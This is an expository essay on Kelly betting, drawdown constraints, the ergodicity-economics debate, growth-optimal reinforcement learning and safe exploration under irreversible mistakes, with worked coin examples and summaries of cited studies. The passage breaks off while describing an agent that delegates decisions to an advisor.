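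Breiman also showed that, under a mild technical condition, no strategy can reach a target more than a fixed number of bets sooner, on average, than the Kelly gambler, however distant the target. Any strategy that differs appreciably from Kelly's takes longer on average when the target is distant enough. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* extends Kelly's and Breiman's results from bets with a limited list of outcomes to any random payoff that has an expected value.

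The central step in the comparison of fortunes is easy to check for the 50/40 coin. Suppose a rival stakes f on a toss where the Kelly gambler stakes 0.25, and both start level. The expected ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly gambler's after the toss is

½ · (1 + 0.5f)/1.125 + ½ · (1 − 0.4f)/0.9 = 1,

whatever f is. Measured against the Kelly gambler, every rival is playing a fair game, and no way of varying the stakes in a fair game produces an advantage on average. It follows that the rival's chance of ever being ten times ahead is at most one in ten.

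A stake that does better in the long run can take many tosses to pull ahead reliably. After 100 tosses, the gambler who stakes 0.25 is ahead of one who stakes everything in about 96% of runs, but ahead of one who stakes 0.125 in only 62%. It takes about 5,200 tosses for that 62% to reach 98%.

A Kelly gambler also avoids ruin without needing a rule against it. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a stake with any chance of losing everything has the worst possible growth rate. Suppose one toss of the coin in a million wiped out the whole stake. The growth rate from betting everything would drop to minus infinity, while the Kelly fraction would still be 0.25 to four decimal places. Ziemba (2016) observes in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* that a Kelly bettor who does not borrow cannot go bankrupt, because they never bet everything.

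Kelly betting does not prevent heavy losses. By Thorp's approximation for small bets, a Kelly gambler's chance of ever falling to a share x of the starting sum is x, so the chance of losing half at some point is 50%. Staking half the Kelly fraction, known as half Kelly, reduces the chance to x³, or 12.5% for losing half, and keeps three quarters of the growth.

Ziemba reports a simulation, repeated 1,000 times, in which a bettor starts with 1,000 units and makes 700 bets, each with an expected gain of 14% of the stake.

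| | Worst run | Median run | Runs that ended ahead | Runs that ended above 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 18 | 17,269 | 870 | 166 |
| Half Kelly | 145 | 8,043 | 954 | 1 |

Even after 700 very favourable bets, 13% of the Kelly runs had not made money, and the worst run had lost 98% of the starting sum.

### When the agent misjudges the odds

For the 50/40 coin, stakes of 0.10 and 0.40 make money grow equally fast, because the expression 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f² is symmetrical around f = 0.25. Gamblers often hear that betting too much reduces growth more than betting too little by the same amount, but that isn't true as stated for this coin.

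Overbetting does more harm than underbetting when the errors are large or are measured as multiples of the best stake. An underbettor forgoes at most 0.62% a toss, by betting nothing, while a gambler who bets everything falls 5.9 percentage points a toss below the best growth rate. Betting half the best stake reduces growth by a quarter, and betting double reduces it to zero.

A gambler who slightly misjudges the odds can end up staking twice the Kelly fraction. If the coin landed heads 47.2% of the time instead of 50%, the edge (the average gain per unit staked) would be half as large and the Kelly fraction would be 0.125. A gambler who kept staking 0.25 would have almost no growth. It takes about 1,300 tosses to distinguish the two coins with reasonable confidence.

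Thorp calculates what happens when the true edge differs from the estimate. The table below scales growth so that 1 is what the estimated Kelly stake would earn if the estimate were right.

| Stake | True edge half the estimate | Estimate right | True edge 1.5 times the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the estimated Kelly stake | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| The estimated Kelly stake | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 times the estimated Kelly stake | −0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

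Half Kelly gives up a good deal of growth when the true edge is larger than expected, so the table alone does not justify it. Thorp favors it because he thinks bettors overestimate their edge more often than they underestimate it. An investor who searches old data for a profitable system will find some that worked by luck. Systems that really work attract money, which drives their returns down. Even in blackjack, where a player can calculate the odds, fatigue and mistakes reduce the edge.

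Staking less also helps a gambler whose estimates are right on average. Suppose poor information leads a gambler to stake 0 on half of all occasions and 0.5 on the other half, when the right stake is always 0.25. Growth is zero in both cases. If the gambler halves every stake, growth is 0.62% on half the occasions and averages 0.31%. More generally, if σ is the standard deviation of the estimated stake as a share of the right one, average growth is highest when the gambler stakes about 1/(1 + σ²) times the estimate. In this example σ is 1, so the best choice is to stake half the estimate.

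A cap of 0.25 would help this gambler just as much, if whoever set it knew the right level. An agent that allowed for its own uncertainty when estimating the edge would already stake less and need neither remedy.

Poor approximations can be as harmful as poor data. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) considers a bet that gains 15% of the stake with probability 95% and otherwise loses 95% of it. The Kelly fraction is two thirds, which gives growth of 4.0% a bet. Two common approximations underweight the rare large loss and so give a stake of 100%, which shrinks wealth by 1.7% a bet.

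Thorp reports that in 1994 he put up $50,000 to test a computer scientist's system for betting on sports. The two deliberately kept their estimates of the edge low because overbetting is penalized more heavily than underbetting. After 101 days of betting, the profit was $123,000, compared with an expected profit of about $89,000, though a single successful test is weak evidence for the staking rule.

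### Sixty-one people and a biased coin

Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested how people bet when the odds are known and in their favor. They gave each of 61 participants $25 and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, enough time for about 300 flips. Participants were told in bold type that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. They could stake any part of their balance on heads or tails at even money, and they kept their final balance up to a maximum of $250. They would learn the size of the maximum only when a winning bet could take them that far. Most were students of economics or finance, or young professionals at finance firms.

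The Kelly fraction for this coin is 20%. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, someone who staked 10%, 15% or 20% of the balance on heads each time had about a 95% chance of reaching the maximum. At 5% or 40%, the chance was about 70%.

Only 21% of participants reached the maximum, counted here as finishing with at least $200, and 28% went bust, counted as finishing with less than $2. The average payout was $91, while steady betting would have been worth almost $240.

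The average stake was 15% of the balance, a sensible level, but individual participants varied their stakes erratically. Eighteen of the 61 bet their whole balance on one flip, some of them on tails. Quite a few believed in raising the stake after a loss. Almost half bet on tails more than five times, although three quarters of those who answered a question about the coin's bias said they believed it favoured heads. Participants showed no sign of improving as they went on.

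Maximising expected winnings doesn't explain the all-in bets. A player who puts the initial $25 on heads has a 60% chance of winning the flip and can never collect more than $250, so the expected payout is at most $150. The expected payout from steady betting was about $90 higher. The players didn't know the maximum, but the same reasoning applies to any maximum that steady betting has more than a 60% chance of reaching. A cap on stakes would therefore have helped these players even if they cared only about expected winnings.

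Haghani and Dewey ran no group with a cap on stakes, so how much one would have helped is unknown. A cap of 20% would have prevented the all-in bets but not the bets on tails, and repeatedly staking 20% on tails loses about 6% of the balance per flip. The sums were also small, and some participants may have been playing for excitement.

Oprea's participants made the opposite mistake by hoarding cash, but they had many periods in which to learn, while these players had half an hour and a single balance. Neither experiment supports a general claim that people take too much or too little risk of ruin.

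### What a limit costs an agent that already bets well

Investors often want to limit how far their wealth can fall, which is different from capping each stake. How much this limit lowers their long-run returns depends largely on the level from which they measure the fall.

Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, measure it from the starting sum. They look for the fixed stakes that grow fastest while keeping the probability of ever falling below a share α of that sum under some level β. This problem is hard to solve directly, so they replace the limit with a stricter condition that a computer can handle easily. Let R be the random factor by which one round multiplies wealth, and let λ = ln β / ln α. Any stakes that satisfy

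E[R^(−λ)] ≤ 1

also respect the limit. To see why, take a starting sum of 1 and consider wealth raised to the power −λ. It begins at 1, and under the condition it does not rise on average. If wealth fell below α, this quantity would exceed 1/β. A quantity that is never negative, starts at 1 and does not rise on average has at most a probability β of ever getting that high. The same reasoning limits a rival's chance of getting ten times ahead of the Kelly gambler.

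For the 50/40 coin, a gambler who stakes 0.25 of their wealth on each toss has between a 63% and 70% chance of falling more than 30% below the starting sum at some point. To bring that chance below 10%, the condition reduces the stake to about 0.067. Growth then falls by slightly more than half, from 0.62% to 0.29% a toss.

Busseti and colleagues also applied their method to a harder problem with 19 risky bets and 100 possible outcomes. They set the same limit, at most a 10% chance of falling below 70% of the starting sum, and estimated the risks from 10,000 simulated runs of 100 rounds each.

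| Betting rule | Growth per round | Chance of falling below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 6.2% | 39.7% |
| Stakes from the condition above | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| The same method, loosened until the simulated risk was close to 10% | 4.7% | 9.9% |
| Kelly stakes, all scaled down equally | about 3.5% | 10% |

Meeting the limit reduced growth by about a quarter with the loosened method of Busseti and colleagues, and by about 44% with scaled-down Kelly stakes. Their method did better here because it spreads the money over more of the bets. In their other example, which had a continuous range of outcomes, the two approaches did about equally well, and a limit of roughly 10% again reduced growth by 44%. For a single bet with two outcomes, such as the coin, both approaches give a fraction of the Kelly stake.

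These costs apply to an agent that has to keep the same stakes forever. An agent that can vary its stakes can protect its starting capital without lowering its long-run growth. The gambler with $1,000 can put $700 in a drawer and bet a quarter of the rest on each toss, so total wealth never falls below $700. The other $300 grows at the full 0.62% a toss, and the money in the drawer eventually becomes a negligible part of the total. Setting the $700 aside puts the gambler about 194 tosses behind one who bets from the full $1,000. After 1,000 tosses, the median gambler with a drawer has about $150,000, compared with about $498,000 without one.

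A floor that rises with wealth lowers long-run returns far more than a fixed floor does. In *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, Grossman and Zhou (1993) consider an investor with a drawdown limit, who must never lose more than a fixed percentage of the highest wealth reached so far. If M is that highest wealth and α is the share to protect, wealth W must stay above αM. For an investor whose tolerance for proportional losses is the same at every level of wealth, they show that the best policy is to invest in risky assets in proportion to the surplus, W − αM, so the investment shrinks towards zero as wealth approaches the floor. A fixed stake could not give the same guarantee, because a long enough run of losses is certain to come eventually.

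Jakša Cvitanić and Ioannis Karatzas took up the problem soon afterwards. Kardaras, Obłój and Platen (2012), in *The Numéraire Property and Long-Term Growth Optimality for Drawdown-Constrained Investments*, solved it for maximum long-run growth in a very general model in which prices move without jumps. The fastest-growing strategy under the floor invests the wealth above the floor in the Kelly portfolio and holds the rest in cash.

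The lost growth follows from this strategy. When wealth is at its record, the surplus is (1 − α)M, so a further rise of 1% in the Kelly portfolio raises wealth, and with it the record, by only (1 − α)%. After a fall, the surplus has to recover in step with the Kelly portfolio before wealth can set a new record. Over a long period, therefore,

growth under the floor = (1 − α) × Kelly growth,

where both rates are measured relative to cash. An investor who refuses ever to be more than 20% below the peak has α = 0.8 and keeps only a fifth of the growth. One who accepts a fall of 50% keeps half. Half Kelly keeps three quarters, but it comes with no guarantee. Unlike the $700 in the drawer, the protected sum goes up with every new record, so it never becomes a small part of the total.

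The formula is only approximate for a game played in separate rounds. According to *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* (2005), the strategy is no longer optimal in the long run in such a game. With the 50/40 coin and a floor 20% below the peak, the strategy still keeps the gambler above the floor, but the typical time to double the money rises from about 112 tosses to more than 500. In the lopsided bet from *On Kelly Betting*, a limit of 20% on the expected maximum drawdown reduces the stake from two thirds to about a tenth, and growth from 4.0% to 0.9% a bet.

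Kardaras and colleagues note that a drawdown limit has essentially the same effect as making the investor more risk-averse. They add that a fund manager might accept a limit despite slower growth because clients tend to withdraw their money after a large drawdown, and the growth formula leaves out withdrawals.

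## Is growth along one path the right yardstick?

A cap on stakes raises the all-in gambler's growth rate and median wealth but lowers expected wealth, so whether it helps depends on which measure should count. The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators argue for the growth rate, and call their research programme ergodicity economics. Several economists have rejected the argument, some in strong terms.

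### The argument for growth

Peters and Gell-Mann reach their conclusion in four steps.

1. An agent makes decisions one after another and lives through only one sequence of results. Money it loses today is not available to stake tomorrow.
2. An expected value matters to an agent only if the agent shares resources with a large group, or if the average over cases matches the average over one agent's time.
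3. Decision theory is about individuals, so the sharing of resources drops out. The two averages of wealth do not match.
4. A rational individual should therefore maximise the growth of wealth over time.

The formula for growth depends on how gains combine. If each bet adds or subtracts a sum that does not depend on current wealth, an agent maximises growth by maximising the expected change in wealth, a criterion that goes back to Christiaan Huygens. If gains compound, the agent maximises the expected change in the logarithm of wealth instead. Peters and Gell-Mann still calculate expected values, but only of these changes, which are ergodic, meaning that one agent's average over time approaches the expected value.

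Their target is expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. It assumes that each person has a utility function, which assigns a value to every level of wealth, and chooses the option with the highest average utility. A cautious person's function flattens as wealth rises, so an extra dollar adds less utility the richer they are. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli proposed a logarithmic function and justified it by psychology. Peters and Gell-Mann derive the same logarithm from compounding, without reference to anyone's tastes. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) extends the method to other processes by looking for a transformation of wealth whose changes are ergodic.

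Peters restated the case in *Nature Physics* in 2019 and accused economic theory of "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, quote his suggestion: "Perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are."

### One agent with one fortune

The first three steps are persuasive for a single gambler who reinvests everything. On the 50/40 coin, an expected gain of 5% a toss is of little use to someone whose money is almost certain to dwindle toward zero. The fourth step is harder to defend, because the growth rate does not determine what the gambler ends up with either.

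Suppose a gambler starts with $1,000 and always bets a quarter of their current wealth, the share that makes wealth grow fastest. After 100 tosses, 31% of such gamblers have less than they started with. The table shows the range that contains about nine runs in ten.

| Tosses | Growth per toss | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.2% to 2.4% | $310 to $11,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.04% to 1.2% | $1,500 to $165 million |

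As play continues, a gambler's growth rate becomes more certain, but the gambler's final wealth becomes less certain. The law of large numbers applies to the average growth per toss, and the error in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses. The wealth the gambler has to live on depends on the total growth over all tosses, and the error in that total grows with the square root of their number.

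Paul Samuelson based his objection to Kelly betting on this gap. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), he accepts that the growth-maximising policy is "virtually certain" to finish ahead in a long enough sequence, but denies that this makes it the best policy for everyone, or even approximately the best. He repeated the point in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), conceding that someone who maximises the mean logarithm of wealth will almost surely beat "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

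His counterexample uses utility functions that are powers of wealth. On the 50/40 coin, they lead to very different stakes.

| What the gambler averages | Best stake | Growth per toss |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 1 | −5.27% |
| Square root of wealth | 0.50 | 0 |
| Logarithm of wealth | 0.25 | 0.62% |
| Minus one divided by wealth | 0.125 | 0.47% |

None of these stakes depends on the number of tosses. For example, the average square root of final wealth is a product of identical factors, one for each toss, so the stake that maximises one factor maximises the product. A longer horizon therefore doesn't move the square-root gambler's stake closer to 0.25.

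Staking 0.25 maximises growth, and after 1,000 tosses a gambler who does so is ahead of one who stakes 0.50 in 96% of runs. That share rises with the number of tosses, but so does the square-root gambler's preference for staking 0.50. Over 100 tosses, this gambler would value staking 0.50 throughout as highly as a certain $3,463, and staking 0.25 as highly as a certain $2,540. Over 1,000 tosses, the two figures are $248 million and $11.2 million.

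About half of the $248 million comes from runs with at least 556 heads, which occur about once in 4,500 attempts and leave the gambler with more than $70 trillion. No casino or market could pay that. Samuelson's logic still holds, but his example is much less relevant in practice, because a realistic limit on winnings would remove most of the reason to stake 0.50. He also considered people whose utility has an upper limit, so that extra wealth eventually stops mattering to them. If their utility is also finite at zero wealth, their best policy usually takes more risk than the growth-maximising policy when they are poor and less when they are rich.

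Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting, calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct and adds that Kelly's supporters never claimed to maximise every utility function. He also quotes Harry Markowitz, who thought it "an unobjectionable use of language" to say that the growth-maximising portfolio does better in the long run. Markowitz did not think this meant that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay should hold it.

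### When ruin is possible but not certain

The growth yardstick can also favor a bet that will probably leave the gambler unable to keep playing. Suppose a gambler with $1,000 can bet on a fair coin as often as they like, winning $500 or losing $400 on each toss. The stakes do not change with wealth, so Peters and Gell-Mann's criterion for this case is the expected change, a gain of $50 a toss. But if the gambler has to stop when they can no longer cover a $400 loss, the chance that they eventually stop is between 61% and 71%.

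Over an endless horizon, the average gain per toss is zero on the paths that stop and $50 on the others. The condition that every path converge to the same figure therefore fails, and there is no single time average to maximise. To choose between this gamble and a certain $10 a toss, the gambler has to weight the paths by their probabilities, which means taking the kind of average over cases that the argument was meant to avoid.

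An agent with a constraint on ruin would take the $10, and one maximising expected value would take the bet. The claim that an agent lives only one path supports neither choice, because the agent does not know in advance which path it will get. This difficulty is easy to miss with the 50/40 coin because, for any fixed stake, nearly all paths approach the same growth rate.

### What other economists object to

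Doctor and colleagues argue that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions over outcomes, and people can use it for a choice they make only once. The average utility need not be an amount that anyone receives, now or over time, so the theory does not require parallel universes or an endless future.

In one constructed case, the growth criterion picks an option that hardly anyone would want. A person has $10,000 and faces three rounds. Option A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, leaving a thousandth of a cent. In each round, option B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing wealth by a number with 200,000 zeros, and otherwise multiplies it by ten. B turns the $10,000 into $10 million with a probability of more than 99.9%, but A has the higher average growth rate.

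Three rounds are hardly a long run, and Peters and Gell-Mann say that their methods were not developed for a person who dies after one bet. The example still exposes a gap, because they give no rule for how many rounds are enough. A person who ranks options by the logarithm of wealth would also choose A. Expected utility theory allows that preference but doesn't require everyone to have it.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, applies both approaches to an investor who splits wealth between a risky and a safe asset. If μ − r is the average return on the risky asset above the safe one and σ is its volatility, growth is highest when the investor puts a share (μ − r)/σ² of wealth in the risky asset. Expected utility theory, with the power functions that Samuelson used, gives a share of (μ − r)/(kσ²), where k measures the investor's aversion to risk. The two shares are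 equal only when k is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility.

If an asset returns 5 percentage points more than the safe one, with a volatility of 20%, the growth rule is to invest 125% of wealth in it, borrowing the extra 25%. An investor with a k of 2 would invest 62.5%. On Peters's account, every investor facing these returns should choose 125%.

Toda then asks what the growth rule offers someone who earns a wage, saves, spends and retires. Economists can write down that person's saving and spending problem and solve it numerically. He finds no corresponding solution in ergodicity economics, and concludes that the programme makes too few testable predictions to count as science. The charge of pseudoscience goes too far, because Toda himself accepts that the portfolio rule can be tested. His question about spending is more damaging. De Finetti's insurer would grow fastest by never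 paying a dividend, but then its owners would receive nothing.

Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation "with a new metaphysical justification". They argue that any such approach conflicts with expected utility theory and cannot do without psychology. Peters and ten co-authors responded in the same issue with *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023). They understood the main criticism to be that growth optimisation works only where no measurable uncertainty remains, and called this a misunderstanding because uncertainty is large in the conditions where their model applies. Ford and Kay published a rejoinder saying that their criticism remained unanswered.

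The coin example supports the reply's factual claim, because a gambler's wealth is still highly uncertain after 100 or 1,000 tosses. But the more uncertainty remains, the less the gambler can rely on a result that holds with probability one only in the limit, so the reply leaves Samuelson's question open.

### Whether people follow the growth rule

Hulme and colleagues also point to laboratory results. The best-known experiment, reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021), tested whether the same people change their attitude to risk when gains start to compound. Under the growth rule, they should behave as if they valued money itself when bets add fixed sums, and its logarithm when bets multiply wealth. A fixed utility function would not change with the type of bet.

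According to Doctor and colleagues, participants started each of the two versions of the experiment with about $150. In both versions they made 312 choices between two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. The gambles in one version added or subtracted money, and those in the other multiplied the balance by a factor. At the end, the experimenters drew 10 of the 312 rounds at random and carried out the participant's choices in them to determine the payment, which could not exceed about $560.

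Meder and colleagues found the predicted shift from roughly linear utility with additive bets to roughly logarithmic utility with multiplicative ones. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) cites a later experiment by Skjold and colleagues (2024) as further support.

Doctor and colleagues dispute what the first experiment shows. Meder and colleagues analysed each round as if participants kept its result, although only the final payment was real. The experimenters also replaced sequences that would have taken the payment outside the permitted range, so the bets were not purely additive or multiplicative. People also find compounding hard to judge, and someone unsure how a series of multiplications will turn out may choose safer bets for that reason alone, which would produce the same shift towards caution.

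Separating the two explanations would require bets that compound but are as easy to understand as additive ones. Even a clean result would not settle Samuelson's objection, which concerns how people should choose rather than how they do. Economists have known for decades that people violate expected utility theory in other ways, so another violation does little to support this alternative.

### An owner with a thousand agents

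Peters and Gell-Mann allow that expected values matter to members of a large group that shares resources, but then set the case aside. It deserves more attention because many owners are in that position, such as those who run a fleet of robots, a chain of shops or a thousand copies of a trading program.

Suppose an owner gives $1,000 to each of a thousand agents. Each agent tosses its own 50/40 coin and stakes everything. After every toss the owner collects all the money and divides it equally again, so money moves from winners to losers and no outsider bears a loss. The owner's wealth changes by the average of a thousand independent results. It falls in a round only if fewer than 445 coins land heads, which happens about once in 4,500 rounds.

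After 100 tosses, the owner's original $1 million has typically become $130 million, compared with an expected value of $131.5 million. About nine owners in ten have between $104 million and $163 million. A lone gambler who stakes everything on each toss typically goes from $1,000 to $5 over the same number of tosses.

The pool need not be large for most of this benefit. The table shows groups that stake everything and share equally after each toss.

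| Agents in the pool | Growth per toss |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.27% |
| 2 | −0.19% |
| 3 | 1.57% |
| 5 | 2.95% |
| 10 | 3.94% |
| 1,000 | 4.87% |

The growth rate of expected wealth is 4.88% a toss whatever the number of agents. As the pool grows, the owner's own growth rate approaches this figure, because the owner receives something very close to the average in every round, before losses can compound. With five or more agents and no borrowing, staking everything maximises both expected wealth and the owner's growth rate, so an owner who fully accepts Peters and Gell-Mann's argument should also tell every agent to stake everything.

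A cap that protects the lone gambler therefore costs this owner money. Limiting each agent's bet to a quarter of its money cuts the pool's growth from 4.87% to 1.24% per toss. After 100 tosses, the owner typically has $3.5 million instead of $130 million.

The refilling matters as much as the number of agents. If the thousand agents keep separate accounts, their combined wealth is typically around $20 million after 100 tosses, most of it held by a few lucky agents, and only a few dollars after 1,000 tosses. The expected value of their combined wealth is the same with or without refilling, but without refilling it depends on runs so rare that a thousand agents are unlikely to include one.

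The agents' outcomes must also be independent. If they all bet on the same coin, the pool behaves exactly like a single gambler. If they share one coin in 48% of rounds and toss separate coins in the rest, a pool that stakes everything does not grow. A fleet of robots running the same faulty software, or a set of funds holding the same shares, may behave much more like one agent than like a thousand.

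In *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, Robson, Samuelson and Steiner (2023) find a related distinction in a general setting. Maximising growth is equivalent to maximising utility when risks strike individuals separately, and to choosing a growth-optimal portfolio when risks strike everyone together.

### Teaching a program to maximise growth

Most reinforcement-learning programs learn to maximize expected rewards, so a designer who cares about a single deployed agent may want a different target. Baumann and colleagues tested this on the 50/40 coin with proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm. The program started with 100 units and chose what share to stake on each toss. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times, for 1,000 tosses each.

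| What the program learned from | Median final return | Average over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the return | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Changes in the logarithm of the return | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Changes in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The program that learned from raw returns did worse even on average, the quantity it was supposed to maximise, because 100 runs contain too few of the rare successes. When Baumann and colleagues ran the same policy a million times, its average rose to about 48,010, above the 15,883 of the program trained on logarithms. Even a million runs give a poor estimate of the true expected value here, which is around 10²³ for a policy of staking everything.

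Both transformed versions still fell well short of the best possible median, about 49,800, which a steady stake of 0.25 would produce. The logarithmic version's median and average were close to those of a steady stake of 0.10. In some repetitions, the transformed programs learned to stake nothing.

A designer who does not know that returns compound cannot simply choose the logarithm. Baumann and colleagues therefore estimate a transformation from a recorded run. They measure how the typical size of a change depends on the current return u, and write its square as v(u). The transformation is

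h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u),

taken up to the current return x. It shrinks changes where they tend to be large and stretches them where they tend to be small. On the coin, the size of a change is proportional to the return, so √v(u) is a constant times u and the integral is a logarithm.

They also tried the method on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a jointed arm to a target. They changed the length of the pole or the arm between training and testing. The transformed version did slightly better with the pole, and only the transformed version coped with the altered arm. Each comparison rests on five runs.

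In *Beyond expected value*, Sheng and Baumann (2025) maximise a weighted mixture of expected reward and an estimate of the time-average growth rate. They estimate the growth rate by adding up the last N rewards, taking the Nth root of the sum's absolute value, and restoring the sum's sign. Maximising the mixture raised the median score for most weightings in the pole problem and in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing.

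The Lunar Lander experiment sets N to 2, so rewards that add up to 100 count as 10 and rewards that add up to −100 count as −10. The gain may come from this damping of extreme rewards, since a square root over two steps is very different from growth over a lifetime. The theory also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out ruin.

*Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts* (Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis, 2026) changes only the training, not the reward or the objective. In its first problem, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a risky one either doubles or halves it. The risky action has the higher expected value until the chance of halving reaches 53%, but the higher growth rate only until that chance reaches 37%. Programs trained on single decisions switched to the safe action at about 53%. When each training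 episode repeated the decision several times, the switching point moved towards 37%.

Their other problem is a bet that triples the stake or reduces it to a fifth. Programs that trained on up to 20 successive rounds learned stakes close to the Kelly fraction, which is 0.375 of wealth when both outcomes are equally likely. But the reward was still the gain in wealth over the episode, and staking everything maximises its expected value. Over 20 rounds with those probabilities, staking everything multiplies wealth by about 12,000 on average and by 0.006 in a typical run. Verbruggen and colleagues attribute the shift to the typical runs, which dominate training. A program that estimated the expected value accurately would stake everything, so the improvement depends on the learner's limitations and might disappear with more data.

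In their 2026 tutorial, Baumann and colleagues report that all three methods have so far worked only in fairly simple environments. The learned transformation depends only on the return, but in a richer environment it should probably also depend on the agent's state and actions. The geometric-mean method handles only a limited set of actions and adds two settings to tune.

None of the three methods forbids any action. Learning from the logarithm comes closest to a survival constraint, because a return of zero would count as an infinite loss. But a program that learns by trial and error detects that loss only after an action has caused it.

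## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

An agent that learns only from its own actions can find out that an action is fatal only by taking it. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two doors. One leads to a room where it earns one point per round forever, and the other leads to a pit where it earns nothing. The agent cannot return through either door, and nothing in the corridor shows which is which.

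Learning theorists judge such an agent by its regret, the gap between what it earned and what the best policy would have earned. They want regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the average loss per round shrinks to zero. Ordinary trial and error can achieve this when a wrong choice sets the agent back only a few rounds, but no learning rule can achieve it with the two doors. The agent learns nothing in the corridor, so its chance of choosing the left door is the same whichever door leads to the points. If that chance is p, the agent earns at most pT points on average when the left door is the right choice, and at most (1 − p)T when the other door is. The smaller of these is at most T/2. Over 1,000 rounds, every rule therefore falls at least 500 points short of the best policy on average in one of the two cases.

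Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same argument with a pair of worlds that differ only in which of two actions is fatal. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Both papers describe how most of the field avoids this problem. Many proofs assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone regularly returns it to the start. Others compare the agent only with what the best policy could earn from the agent's current position, so an agent already in the pit counts as performing perfectly.

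### Agents that try everything

Aiming for even that lenient standard can be dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents whose expected future reward approaches the best available from their current situation, in every environment that a computer could simulate. They prove that if the agent's real environment has no "heaven", meaning no course of action that brings nearly the maximum reward forever, then any given event, such as the agent's destruction, will either happen or become permanently out of reach.

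The proof rests on the fact that such an agent must keep trying every sequence of actions. Suppose it has tried some sequence n times and never tries it again. Another environment fits all its experience equally well, but in it one more try would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must try again, and the same holds after every further try. If each try has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a risk of one in a thousand per try, that is 0.7% after 5,000 tries.

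An agent can avoid this only by losing every opportunity to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. A delivery robot that could never get near a crowd, a road or a staircase would be safe in this sense, but it could make few deliveries.

The result applies to agents that must do well in every possible environment. An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability can decide to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives half a point. Another gives nothing until some unknown date and a full point from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start is worth 0.5875 points per step, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever yield a point falls to 1 in 103. Another try is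 then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring for good without being forbidden to continue, though it may miss the higher reward.

### Going only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let a robot explore only if it can probably get home. The robot starts with a set of possible maps and a probability for each. Before every move, it works out the best way home from each square. It then looks for the plan that explores most while keeping its chance of getting home at least δ if someone recalls it at a random moment. It makes one move, updates its maps and plans again. Solving this exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so the algorithm uses a stricter condition that is quick to check.

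Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover, using height data from a 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could get permanently stuck in a crater. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of getting home | Uncertainty removed |
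|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. It explored less than the rover did under every constraint level in the table, and the loosest level led to the most exploration. This is consistent with the smaller-set argument, because the unconstrained rover was not exploring as well as it could have. Its algorithm gave a bonus for seeing new ground and assumed the rover could always return.

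A version of the constraint that used the average of all the possible maps did as badly as no constraint, even at 98%. Averaging can hide slopes that would trap the rover. If a slope is equally likely to be passable or impassable, the average map treats it as a slope the rover can cross on half its attempts. The rover then expects to get home by trying again, although retrying never works if the slope is impassable.

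The rule worked because the robot already had a good deal of information about what could trap it, including satellite data and the steepest slope it could climb. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) likewise starts from a set of points known to be safe and expands it cautiously.

A rule that the agent must always be able to return would not solve the two-door problem. Neither door opens from the far side, so the rule would forbid both, even if the agent knew for certain which one led to the reward.

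### Asking someone who knows

Kosoy's solution is to let the agent hand a decision to an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every situation. The agent starts with a finite list of possible worlds, each paired with a guess about how the advisor behaves in it. It then repeats three steps.

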